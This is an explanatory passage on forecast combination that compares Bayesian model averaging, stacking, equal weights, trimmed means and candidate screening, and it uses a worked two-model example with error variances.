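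The result depends on the assumption that the nonzero coefficients are roughly normal, though simulations with other distributions still recovered the right share of useful predictors. The method can also misclassify a small model as large when many useless predictors, in combination, closely approximate a few useful ones. In two of the six datasets, the evidence pointed toward one large model with every predictor and heavy shrinkage rather than averaging across different sets of predictors.

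### When every candidate is wrong

In an open model space, posterior probabilities still tend to concentrate on the closest candidate, because its lead in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n. Bayesian averaging therefore eventually puts nearly all its weight on one model, even if a mixture of wrong models would forecast better.

Suppose two wrong models have normally distributed errors with variances of 1.0 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.5. The first model's log-likelihood grows faster by half the log of 1.1, or 0.048 per observation. After 200 observations, its expected lead is 9.5, which makes it about 14,000 times as probable as the second. Bayesian averaging then gives the first model almost all the weight and has an error variance of 1.0. Averaging the forecasts with weights of 55% on the first model and 45% on the second gives an error variance of 0.785.

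Stacking looks for that mixture directly. For M candidates, it chooses nonnegative weights w_1 to w_M that add up to one and maximize the held-out score of the combined forecast:

Σ log[w_1 g_1(y_t) + … + w_M g_M(y_t)],

where g_i(y_t) is the density that model i gave to observation t using only earlier data. Another version minimizes the squared error of the combined forecast. Because stacking judges the combination, a second model can keep a large weight indefinitely if its errors differ from the first model's. McLatchie and Vehtari describe stacking as the more robust choice when no candidate is true.

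This also means that a model's own score is a poor guide to whether it belongs in an average. Occam's window could exclude the second model here, although including it lowers the error variance by more than a fifth. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Non-nested least-squares model averaging*, instead judge each candidate by how much it improves the average after all the weights are recalculated. Their program creates new candidates by adding, removing and swapping predictors. On 26 of 32 regression datasets, it had a lower average error than all six selection methods tested. These were not forecasting problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to time series.

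### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In the two-model example, equal weights give an error variance of 0.787, compared with 0.785 for the best weights. Estimating the weights from m past forecasts adds about 0.785/m to the variance, so equal weights do better until m reaches about 330. This added error grows with more candidates because there are more weights to estimate. Elliott and colleagues doubt that choosing weights by held-out log score would work well for a very large set of models, and they note that no other weighting scheme has systematically beaten equal weights in practice.

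*Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy* (2025) warns that an equally weighted average works poorly when only a few models are good or when many share the same bias. It uses a trimmed mean instead, which leaves out the most extreme forecasts. Trimming would also protect against the occasional explosive forecast from a multiplicative trend, but not against a bias that most of the models share.

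Another option is to screen the candidates before averaging them. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a method by Lichtendahl and Winkler that removes models less accurate than a simple benchmark and excludes pairs whose errors are highly correlated.

If a program has already fitted every candidate in order to select one, averaging them takes almost no extra computing. Later updates take more, because a forecaster who keeps the selected form re-estimates only one model each month, whereas an average of 30 models needs 30 fits.

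An average is also harder to explain than a single model. Averaging linear regressions gives another linear regression, but it usually includes every predictor. Bayesian averaging helps by giving the probability that each predictor belongs in the model, but McLatchie and Vehtari point out that correlated predictors split this probability. Two nearly identical interest rates might each get 50%, and a reader could conclude that neither matters much even though the model almost certainly needs one of them.
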